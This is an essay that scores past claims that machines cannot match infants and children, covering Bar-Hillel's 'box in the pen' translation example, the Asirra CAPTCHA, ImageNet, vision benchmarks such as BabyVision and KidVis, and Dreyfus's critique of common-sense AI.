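# The track record of claims that machines cannot do what infants do

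## What does it mean to say that a machine cannot do what an infant does?

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to an adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This observation is known in artificial intelligence (AI) as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, because seeing and moving are ancient skills and abstract thought is a recent one. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan complains that AI researchers repeat the paradox as fact although nobody has ever tested it.

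The sentence is one of many similar claims made since the 1950s. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have picked out things that nearly every small child learns, such as recognising a face or knowing that a toy box will not fit inside a fountain pen, and argued that machines would lack these abilities for a long time or for good.

The idea is older than Moravec's version of it. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to a split in the field between about 1955 and 1965. One camp wrote programs that proved theorems and played games. The other built machines to recognise letters, sounds and pictures, tasks the first camp thought rather trivial. Newell, who belonged to the first camp and admitted to being a partisan, wrote that in reaction "a myth grew up" that the higher reasoning functions were easy to automate and the ones people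 share with animals were hard.

Newell also noticed that people deny machines whichever mental abilities look problematic at the time. In the 1940s the missing ability was purpose, and in the 1950s it was intelligence. In the 1960s, once programs had begun to solve problems, some people said that they could never really learn. A sceptic who keeps moving to a new ability never has to admit being wrong, and an enthusiast can claim success on a test much easier than the one the sceptic had in mind. A fair count therefore has to judge both sides by the claim as it was written, and be clear about what kind of claim it was.

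### Permanent, method and timing claims

Take one ability, finding a toy after watching someone hide it under a blanket, and three invented claims about it:

- *Permanent claim:* no machine will ever do this.
- *Method claim:* no program made of hand-written rules will do this.
- *Timing claim:* no machine will do this before 2040.

Suppose a robot finds the toy in 2035, controlled by a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. The permanent claim and the timing claim are both false, but the method claim could still be true because the robot didn't use hand-written rules. If the robot had first succeeded in 2045 instead, the timing claim would have been true, but the permanent claim would still be false. All three claims would be false only if a rule-based program succeeded before 2040.

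The claims also differ in how they can be settled. A timing claim is confirmed if no machine has done the task by the stated date. A permanent claim can only be refuted, because a machine might always do the task later. Method claims are harder to settle because engineers combine methods, and people can disagree about whether a trained network with a few added rules counts as an example of the method in question.

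*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions differently, into timelines, scenarios, plans, and "issues and metastatements", a class that includes both proofs of impossibility and complaints about particular approaches. Grouping those two together suits the paper's purposes, but it hides the distinction that matters most for claims about childhood abilities, because a critic who was right about hand-written rules can easily be remembered as wrong about machines.

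### What infants can do, and how psychologists find out

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget placed the beginnings of object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, at around eight or nine months, when babies start pulling away a cloth to get the toy beneath. At that age, a baby who has found the toy several times under one cloth will often go back to that cloth even after watching someone hide the toy under another. This mistake fades at around twelve months. At about six months, babies seem to treat a reaching hand as going for a particular object, and they look longer if it then goes for a different one. Babies say their first words at around a year, some months after they begin to understand a few common nouns. All these ages vary a good deal from child to child.

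Searching for a toy takes planning and control of the arms as well as knowledge, so a baby who does not search may still know where the toy is. Psychologists avoid this problem with violation-of-expectation tests, which require a baby only to look. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman repeatedly showed five-month-olds a flat screen that swung up from the table and over through a half circle, until the babies grew bored and looked away sooner. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In one test event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped where the box would have blocked it. In the other, it swung through the whole half circle, as if the box were no longer there. The babies looked longer at this impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with the same movement.

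On the usual reading, the babies expected the hidden box to stop the screen and were surprised when it did not. Critics have suggested instead that some of the babies were not yet bored and preferred the swing they knew. Researchers measure how long the babies look and infer surprise from that. Researchers who now test AI models on such scenes must likewise infer knowledge from a measured response.

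### Rules for scoring a claim

To score a claim, we first record the year the author made it, so that we can measure its survival time, the number of years it lasts. We then use the test the author named or, if the author named none, one the author would plainly have accepted at the time.

Working out what an author would have accepted takes some care. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version of an argument that evidence could refute, and they warn against the debating trick of exaggerating an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own. One of their examples is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a statement that a formal system can express but, if the system is consistent, cannot prove). As it stands, the argument sets no limit on what a machine might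 do. Armstrong and colleagues extract from it the much weaker but testable claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

The first result that meets the test can mislead in two ways. The ability may not last. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) records a sum about frogs on a log (six frogs, two leave, three join) that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 completed correctly with "seven" in 2020 and wrongly with "5" in 2022. The machine may also have been trained on the question. When researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gave the later model GPT-4 a logic puzzle that had gone viral in 2015, it solved the original wording flawlessly, but the puzzle has its own Wikipedia page, and the solution was very probably in the model's training text. A record of the date of a first pass should therefore also note whether later systems kept the ability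 and whether they could handle a fresh version of the question.

Four verdicts cover the outcomes.

- **Fell.** A machine met the test, by a route the author had not considered.
- **Fell by a route the author had excluded.** A machine met the test in a way the author had looked at and dismissed. This is worse for the author, whose reasons fail along with the conclusion.
- **Stands.** No machine has met the test or, for a timing claim, none did before the date.
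- **Cannot be scored.** No result that anyone can describe would count against the claim.

Moravec's own sentence gets no verdict. It describes how things stood in 1988 and makes no forecast.

### A worked example: the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a logician and one of the first people to work on machine translation. According to *Machine Translation* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024), he thought he had probably been the only person in the world working on it full-time in June 1952, and by 1958 there were about 250. By then he had come to think that most of them were pursuing an unrealistic goal, fully automatic high-quality translation, which meant output as good as a qualified translator's with no human editing.

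*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on one short passage. A boy called John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is happy. The passage includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has just two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice, but Bar-Hillel claims that "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer to determine" the same thing.

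His reason is that the reader decides by knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and a computer does not have that knowledge. Neither the grammar nor a dictionary decides the matter.

Bar-Hillel then ruled out the ways around this, and the verdict depends on how he did it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel called this a prejudice. He argued that a long enough stretch of text settles the meaning for an intelligent reader, and that Weaver had replaced the reader with a computer without acknowledging the change. He used a pair of sentences to show how little the neighbouring words may help. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but the same link will make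 it misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen".

His colleagues usually asked why one should not just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would mean supplying it with a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense, because they infer them when needed. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on, without having stored each of these facts. He conceded that one could envisage a machine drawing such inferences, but said nobody had made a serious proposal for one that would draw them when a person would. A special rule written just for this sentence would fail on the next example.

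The words "or imaginable" make Bar-Hillel's 1960 claim permanent. Elsewhere in the same few pages, he says only that the goal is out of reach for the foreseeable future, which is a claim about timing without a date. His attack on Weaver is a claim about method. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote both that the field would probably stay stuck without a radical change of approach and that, to a growing minority including himself, it seemed quite certain that machine output "will never approach" that of qualified translators. These two statements are in tension. The 1960 date is also slightly uncertain, because *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) opens in almost the same words, but people cite the 1960 version.

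The test comes ready-made. Give a machine the passage, and see whether it chooses the enclosure, with no rule written specially for the purpose.

For decades nobody had much reason to think that it would. At a 1995 symposium, Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, attributed Bar-Hillel's fame to his having correctly predicted the field's obstacles, and Macklovitch (1996) gave a paper titled *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. Neural networks had taken over translation by 2020, when a Chinese group built a test suite named after Bar-Hillel's example sentence. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Box is in the Pen* (the later date is that of a reposting), wrote 1,200 items, each a Chinese sentence with one right and one wrong English translation. Many come in pairs in which changing a single noun changes the structure of the whole phrase.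 For example, one Chinese phrase means "repair the legs of the table" when it ends with "table leg", but "the hammer that repairs the table" when it ends with "hammer". The best translation system scored 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the systems' answers were consistent in no more than 31% of cases.

Four years later, Farrell (2024) reported in *You, human*, a column in a magazine for professional translators, using three systems to translate the original passage into Italian. Google Translate and DeepL both translated "pen" as *recinto*, an enclosure of the kind that holds sheep. GPT-4 chose *penna*, the writing tool. *Recinto* counts as a pass if "pen" has only two meanings, as Bar-Hillel assumed. Some system may well have passed earlier, since nobody seems to have tried the sentence year by year. The first pass therefore came no later than 2024, and the survival time is at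 most 64 years.

The sentence is famous, so it may appear in training text along with its answer. Bar-Hillel's own safeguard was to offer another example, and language models have done well on some other words. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two uses of an ambiguous noun had the same meaning, given a list of its possible meanings. The larger Llama 3 and DeepSeek models were right about 98% of the time on "bank" and 97% on "seal", but only 73% and 76% on "club". A small Mistral model scored 54% on "seal", little better than chance. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. Machines can now use context to choose between the meanings of ordinary words, and they succeed far too often for memorised puzzles to explain it.

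The permanent claim failed, and by a route Bar-Hillel had excluded. Today's translation systems learn from huge amounts of text and then choose each word based on the words around it, which is recognisably Weaver's proposal with a great deal of training added. Bar-Hillel had criticised the "Overestimation of Statistics" in a section of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the longer survey to which his argument is an appendix. A defender could answer that the surrounding words are still not enough by themselves, and that training has supplied the missing facts about boxes and pens. But then training has produced something close to the universal encyclopedia, which Bar-Hillel had also dismissed.

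His claim about timing did much better, and it stands. Thirty-five years later, specialists still thought he was nearly right, and few people mean a longer period than that by "the foreseeable future".

The pen sentence does not settle the broader claim about translation as good as a professional's. Bar-Hillel conceded that such sentences might not appear on a given page, or even in a whole article, but said that a human would have to check the output as long as they appeared sometimes. Occasional failures are enough to support that argument, and people who look for them find them. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2016) is a list of failures, first by Google Translate, then by DeepL and, by March 2023, by ChatGPT. Davis warns against treating the list as any kind of benchmark, and human translators make mistakes too. The proper test would compare unedited machine translations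 with the work of qualified human translators.

### Ability or only performance?

Farrell reported the pass but denied that it proved Bar-Hillel wrong. He argued that computers had learned which words tend to occur together and had not acquired a sense of size. He added that the passage is ambiguous even for a person, since John might live on a farm and have left his toys with the sheep. His own counterexample is the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which came out in Italy as *Brian di Nazareth*. A translator who knows this, or thinks to check, will restore the English title. GPT-4 failed to do so each time Farrell tried it.

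The objection is old and has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, one success is poor evidence of a general ability, because the machine may have used a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, gives a good example. Suppose a program gets the toy box right by using a rule that containers do not go inside writing pens. It will then get a pen refill wrong, because a refill is a container that does go inside a pen. People get the refill right because they know about pens. This form of the objection is entirely testable, using more and stranger examples. Such tests still find a gap on word meanings, at least for models up to about 2025. *Inspicio* (2026) and the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) both summarise a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues. The *Technical Manual* says the leading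 language models match specialised systems, while *Inspicio* says they only approach those systems and trail expert human annotators. The *Technical Manual* also reports a 2026 overview by Navigli that finds persistent failures on rare senses.

The strong form of the claim is that no amount of correct output would be enough. Chen distinguishes what understanding is from how anyone could tell that a system has it, and holds that good behaviour is at best a fallible sign. When a chatbot passes a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, researchers tend to conclude that the test was flawed. Chen thinks that to be confident a translation program understands, one would have to look inside it and find either suitable inner representations or a suitable link between its words and the world. Chen borrows a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander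 Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps the cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages without ever encountering the things they talk about. Centrone and colleagues are closer to the opposite view. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that translation needs a human grasp of the whole situation, and they conclude that the success of language models calls his critique into question "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", a qualification that grants much of Chen's point about behaviour.

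Much of the dispute depends on whether "understanding" means more than reliable success on new cases. If it doesn't, the dispute is about how many new cases are enough, and harder tests narrow it. If it does, machines may pass every test without refuting the claim that they lack understanding, and the verdict has to be "cannot be scored". Part of Chen's argument can still be right or wrong. Chen predicts that the gaps will eventually show, because text can never hold the full complexity of the world.

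Developmental psychologists have faced the same difficulty for decades. A five-month-old cannot explain why the swinging screen held its attention, and researchers cannot read its expectation directly from its brain. Instead, they vary the scene, moving the box out of the screen's path or changing its height, and check whether infants look longer at the events that would surprise a baby who knew about the box. Each result that matches the prediction makes explanations that don't involve such knowledge less plausible. The results never quite rule those explanations out, but most psychologists still credit infants with some knowledge of hidden objects. A critic who demands stronger evidence from a machine needs a reason that would not also count against the baby. Possible reasons are that babies have bodies and handle real objects, and that a machine, unlike a baby, may have been trained on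 the literature about the test.

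## Can machines see what a small child sees?

Looking-time tests suggest that babies of three or four months can tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. In 2007, Jeremy Elson and colleagues at Microsoft thought this task was hard enough for computers that they built a security system on it. Their system, Asirra, was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Visitors saw twelve photographs from a pet adoption site and had to pick out the cats.

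### Cats, birds and a joke about a scale

People solved Asirra 99.6% of the time in under thirty seconds. "Barring a major advance in machine vision", its designers expected a program to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it. That prediction lasted about a year. In 2008, the computer scientist Philippe Golle used methods that were ordinary at the time to train a program on the colours and textures of the photographs. It classified a single photograph correctly about 83% of the time, giving it about a 1 in 10 chance of getting all twelve right, which is enough for a bot that can try thousands of times.

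Golle's program was still much worse than a person. In a public contest that ended in early 2014, the winning program classified 98.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly. At that rate it would solve a whole puzzle about 88% of the time.

The major advance that the designers had set aside came between Golle's program and the 2014 winner. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs first published in 2009, has a yearly contest. In the 2012 contest, programs learned from 1.2 million pictures and then had five guesses to name the main object in each new picture, choosing from 1,000 categories. A neural network entered by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. By early 2015, a network had got below 5.1%, the commonly quoted figure for human error.

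That human baseline, the score people get on the same test, came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 of the pictures. A second volunteer, who labelled fewer, did much worse, getting about 12% wrong. Many of the errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between ImageNet's more than one hundred breeds of dog. No small child could pass such a test, but it requires only naming one object from a fixed list, and a child gets far more out of a picture than that.

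The best-known claim about recognising objects came in September 2014, two years after the 2012 result, in Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd*. A programmer in the comic can check within hours whether a photograph was taken in a national park, but says she needs "a research team and five years" to check whether it shows a bird. In the comic's hidden caption, Munroe mentions a professor in the 1960s who gave students one summer to solve roughly this problem. About four weeks after the comic appeared, the photo site Flickr put up a page that did both jobs. The forecast was already out of date when Munroe drew the comic, since dozens of ImageNet's categories are birds. It was still a rather good estimate of the work involved, because a research team published ImageNet in 2009 and the problem was solved five years later.

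Karpathy had set a harder test in October 2012, the month of the ImageNet result. His blog post, subtitled "we are really, really far away", discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly puts a foot on the scale and the people around them laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice that some of the figures are reflections, that the foot adds to the reading, and that the man doesn't know about it but his colleagues do. Karpathy suspected that machines would need bodies and years of experience to interpret such a scene.

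OpenAI announced GPT-4, a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text), in March 2023. Karpathy, who was working at OpenAI again, said that it had solved his example, but he worried that his own post was in the training data. His claim survived for ten years and five months at most. He had written "really, really far" without giving a date, so the timing claim cannot be scored. He had also tentatively suggested that a machine would need a body, and that claim failed because GPT-4 never had one.

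### Ten years of describing scenes

One famous photograph is weak evidence. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) offers a better test of the same ability, using 200 pictures. Research assistants collected 100 film frames that require reasoning about what people are doing to one another. The other 100 were plainer pictures from MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Twenty people described each picture, and fifty others voted for the best description, which became the gold standard. Murlidaran and Eckstein then scored nine models released between 2017 and 2025 by how closely their descriptions matched it in meaning.

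One film frame shows a boy yelping as a chuckling nurse vaccinates him. The 2017 model described "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". A 2024 model from OpenAI described a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who reacts energetically. On the film frames, the four older models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five multimodal models came close to the top-ranked ones. The older models had done much better on the plainer photographs, so results on those alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

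Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the models' mistakes. A model could fail to detect an object that mattered, misname it, invent one, or recognise it and leave it out of the description. All of these had nearly disappeared by 2025. The remaining mistake was that models sometimes relied on different parts of a picture from the ones people relied on. The researchers found this by blacking out a third of each picture at a time to see which parts the description depended on. This mistake seems to matter least. Descriptions with no identified error had an average similarity of 0.71 to the gold standard, compared with 0.56 for those where model and people relied on different regions and 0.38 for those with an invented object.

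Film frames circulate online, so the models might have been trained on them. To check, the researchers tested the models on another 100 pictures that nobody had posted online, and found the same pattern. The scoring is a weaker point. The researchers used software from Google and OpenAI to measure similarity, but compared its scores with human ratings only for descriptions by three of the older models. The software may be less reliable at ranking good descriptions against each other.

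The models also only had to write one sentence about what was probably happening. That sentence can be right even if the model has miscounted the people or mixed up left and right. Murlidaran and Eckstein make this point and warn against concluding that the models match people at perception in general.

### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, went after what a one-sentence description leaves out. Their test, released in January 2026, has 388 questions, each about a different picture, in four groups:

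- *Fine-grained discrimination* (163 questions): find the one odd figure among many, or the shadow that fits a shape.
- *Spatial perception* (91): count stacked blocks when some are hidden, or choose the correct side view of an object.
- *Visual tracking* (83): follow a line through a tangle, or find the way through a maze.
- *Visual pattern recognition* (51): work out which picture continues a series.

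The researchers chose types of questions from textbooks for children under twelve and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar pictures. They threw out pictures that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts, working separately, had to agree on every answer.

Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes when counting blocks, while no model scored above 21.2% on that task.

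The comparison with children rests on much less evidence. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school, took only a 20-question version of the test during one 45-minute class period. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

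Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that even three-year-olds can solve these tasks "effortlessly", but their results do not support this. The best model beat the three-year-olds, and even the graduates got only 80% on finding two identical figures and 78% on unfolding a cube. The test's name is misleading, because the tasks are closer to a puzzle book for schoolchildren than to anything a baby does. Still, the best model scored 44 points below the adults, which is a large gap.

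The models' errors are more informative than their scores. In one puzzle, three winding lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line as curving down, going round the outside and ending at the green bin, but the line ends at the blue one. The model had switched to another line at a crossing, so it also matched the apple core to the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues call this losing the identity of the line. They found three other recurring failures. Models missed small differences of outline when fitting a piece into a gap. When working out side views, they described heights column by column and failed to account for which objects stood in front of others. In pattern puzzles, they followed the colours instead of the changing structure.

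The paper attributes all four to a "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that the models turn a picture into something like language before they reason about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words. The exact shape of a curve, for example, is harder to describe than a red car on a road. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Models did best on puzzles with a rule that can be stated, such as rotation, where one model reached 70%. When the researchers trained a small model further, rewarding it for correct answers to 1,400 similar questions, its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

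Other results in the same paper fit the language explanation less well. If words were the obstacle, models that answer by drawing on the picture should avoid it. The researchers tested image generators on 280 adapted questions, and the best scored 18.3%, with zero on mazes and line tracing. They warn against comparing these scores directly with those of models that answer in words, and drawing a precise line is a separate skill. On one set of line-following questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% while several rivals scored zero, so one model had already overcome much of the difficulty, whatever its cause. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different cause. Many vision networks first cut a picture into small square patches, which breaks up a continuous line before the model begins to follow it. Neither group tested its explanation by changing only the suspected cause.

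### Does solving a picture with code count as seeing?

The best published score then rose in six months from barely half the adult score to within four points of it. By June 2026, LLM Stats, a benchmark-tracking site, listed Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, at 68.5%. In July, the launch page for its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gave results for five leading models, all of which could write and run Python programs while they worked. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. Moonshot was selling one of these models and some of its staff had helped write BabyVision, but it reported higher scores for two competitors than for its own model.

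With a few lines of Python, a model can enlarge a corner of the picture, separate the colours, or count patches that don't touch. It can also solve a maze by searching outward from the entrance through every open square until it reaches the exit. Moonshot AI gives no BabyVision scores without Python, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from other tests. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard picture puzzles in the same table, Python doubled the scores of Claude Fable 5 (from 23% to 46%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (from 17% to 34%). On a test of mathematics with diagrams, it added only a few points for Fable 5, which was already near 95%.

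*ResVision*, a paper from November 2026, breaks down BabyVision scores by type of question. Its method resizes the picture to suit the model and lets the model inspect parts of it without losing the surroundings. The scores are averages over four models, including Kimi K3.

| Type of question | Gemini 3 Pro, January | Four models, answering directly | The same four with *ResVision* | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
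| Fine-grained discrimination | 46.2% | 42.3% | 78.1% | 92.3% |
| Visual pattern recognition | 53.9% | 64.1% | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Spatial perception | 53.7% | 39.7% | 68.1% | 94.7% |
| Visual tracking | 43.4% | 40.0% | 50.7% | 94.6% |

Weighted by the number of questions, the four models average about 44% when they answer directly and 72% when given a better-sized picture and a second look. This gain suggests that a good part of what looked like missing visual ability in January was closer to trouble making out detail. It also weakens the idea that language is the bottleneck for fine detail, since the models reason in the same way as before. However, scores on following a line improved by less than 11 points and stayed more than 40 points below the adults' scores. The direct scores are low for late 2026, though the average may hide a strong model.

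People use aids too. A child doing a maze puts a finger on the page, and an adult counting blocks may tick them off. BabyVision has no rule against such aids, so by the test as written, the claim that AI systems cannot do these puzzles had been very nearly disproved by July 2026.

The case against counting it is that the puzzles were a stand-in for what Chen and colleagues wanted to measure, which was abilities that babies have before they can talk, such as keeping track of a moving object. A baby can do that immediately, for any object, while everything moves. A program written for one still picture doesn't work on the next, let alone on a scene that changes many times a second.

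How much a correct answer shows about a model's vision depends largely on what the program does. Enlarging a corner of the image is like leaning closer, because the network still has to recognise what is there. A maze solver, which programmers have had for decades, does the visual work itself, so a correct answer shows that the model can recognise a maze and choose the right tool. That is enough for most practical purposes, but it is poor evidence that the model can follow a line by looking, and the tracking scores in *ResVision* suggest that many models still can't do this well. Anyone who scores a claim about machine vision should therefore record whether the machine could run code, much as they would note whether a person had a calculator.

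### Children's tests and clock faces

Wang and colleagues' test, KidVis, has ten tasks that six- and seven-year-olds should find easy, with fifty multiple-choice questions for each. The tasks include assembling jigsaws, finding hidden figures, and searching a scrambled grid for numbers in ascending order. Children averaged 95.3 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 67.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5, and most open models scored below 40. Tracking was again the leading models' weakest ability. GPT-5 scored 48 on tracking and 82 on visual memory, its strongest ability.

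One task is to count body parts on animals and people that have the wrong number of them. Models often answered four when shown a cat with five legs. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on what they have learned about cats than on the picture. Adults make this kind of mistake when they skim, but the children in the study rarely did.

"The children" were three children, enough to show that the questions are easy for some children of that age but too few to say much about the average one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, judging by BabyVision's history since January. The paper reports that larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same family. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 34.3, 38.6 and 36.3 at three increasing sizes. In two other open families, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-Next, scores levelled off as the models grew.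 The researchers conclude from this that basic perception needs new designs rather than more scale. However, none of these models scored above 40, and the paper does not compare the leading proprietary models by size.

Clock reading, one of the KidVis tasks, also has its own test. ClockBench, which Alek Safar published in September 2025, uses 180 drawings of clocks with hands, some with unusual faces. People read about 89% of them correctly, and the best of eleven models about 13%. People's wrong answers were typically off by a few minutes, and the best model's by an hour. Most children learn to read a clock at school, not in infancy, but the task is relevant here because it requires telling two similar lines apart and measuring an angle exactly, both of which models have trouble with elsewhere. Wang and colleagues noticed models giving only rough descriptions, such as "pointing near 7".

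Such tests tend not to stay useful for long. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 survey of AI, reports that tests meant to be hard for years become saturated within months, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. A gap measured in 2025 may therefore have changed since.

### What a picture does not show

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent large gap. Its questions are about things a viewer has to infer, such as whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars or why a person in a clip stopped running after a bus, whereas BabyVision's are about things visible in the picture. The test has 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about videos. Models answer in free text, so they cannot find the answer by eliminating options. Another model grades the answers against a checklist,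 and two alternative graders agreed with it more than 95% of the time.

Twenty people scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and most scored below 40%. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped to 6.6% when the pictures were removed, so the questions require looking at them. The models did worst on questions about social understanding, averaging 24.4%, compared with 34.1% on everything else.

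The contrast with BabyVision is sharpest for the models that took both tests.

| | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% | 93.1% |

Qwen3.8-Max is a similar case. When Alibaba (2026) launched it in August, it ranked second in Vision Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers about a picture, and it scored 33.0% here.

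Tools explain part of the contrast. Guo and colleagues retested some models on 388 of the questions, using software that let them work in many steps and examine the material repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. Looking again helped models find clues they had missed and correct objects they had misidentified. But the number of depth mistakes, where a model takes two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, barely changed, going from 102 to 101. More thinking did not reliably help either. On questions about what had happened before the picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra's score fell 14 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort by one step.

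Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging size or which way something faces, 41% to not inferring what was hidden or unstated, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. This seems to conflict with Murlidaran and Eckstein's finding that recognition errors had almost disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the answers to Guo and colleagues' questions often depend on details such as whether a gap is two or three metres wide, which rarely matter when describing the gist of a scene.

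People score high partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers kept only the 15% of written questions on which every reviewer agreed. The test is also aimed at attentive adults. Two-year-olds, who sometimes seriously try to climb into a toy car the size of a shoe, would do badly on the parking question.

Guo and colleagues conclude that current ways of scaling up models have brought limited progress on this kind of vision, but their own results give some reason to doubt that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5%, and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Opus 4.8 was still among the leading models in Moonshot's table in July, three months before the test came out.

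## Did machines acquire everyday common sense?

Sentences leave more for people to fill in than pictures do. Anyone who reads that a toddler has dropped a phone into the fish tank knows that the phone is wet and that its owner will be upset. AI researchers call such knowledge common sense, and critics have said since the 1960s that computers would not acquire it.

### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

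In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that their programs could solve certain kinds of problems but gave no insight into intelligence. Newell and Simon attacked his report vigorously.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to show the "simple intelligent behavior characteristic of children", such as playing games and reading sentences. He cited Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and pointed out that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves in October 1960.

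Dreyfus illustrated the argument with the example of betting on a horse. A bettor can usually get by with the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But now and then the race depends on something else, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program could never finish checking every such fact, because nobody can list them all, but if it ignores them it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He thought that people avoid this dilemma by keeping such facts at the edge of their attention, ready for when they matter.

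Dreyfus argued that adding a second program to pick out the relevant facts would not fix this, because that program would need its own way of telling the essential from the inessential, and therefore a third program, and so on without end. In his view, people can stop because they have needs. They feel uneasy before they can say why, and they discover what they needed when some action makes the feeling go away. He found a similar problem in language. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn, so a machine that has to settle every meaning exactly has nowhere to start.

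In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traced these human abilities to having a body and being in a situation. People learn what a chair is by having knees that bend, getting tired, and sitting down thousands of times, not from a list of facts. On this view, common sense is largely a skill, like swimming, and nobody could write all of it down as rules.

As a claim about the method of writing rules by hand, this has held for 61 years. The most determined attempt to prove it wrong was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter everyday knowledge into a computer as logical statements. Its staff entered millions of them, but the result fell far short of a child's common sense. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's criticisms "astoundingly prescient" and add that he was often right for the right reasons, for instance about ambiguity. Muehlhauser (2016) read the early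 forecasts in context and considered Dreyfus the most substantive critic of the period.

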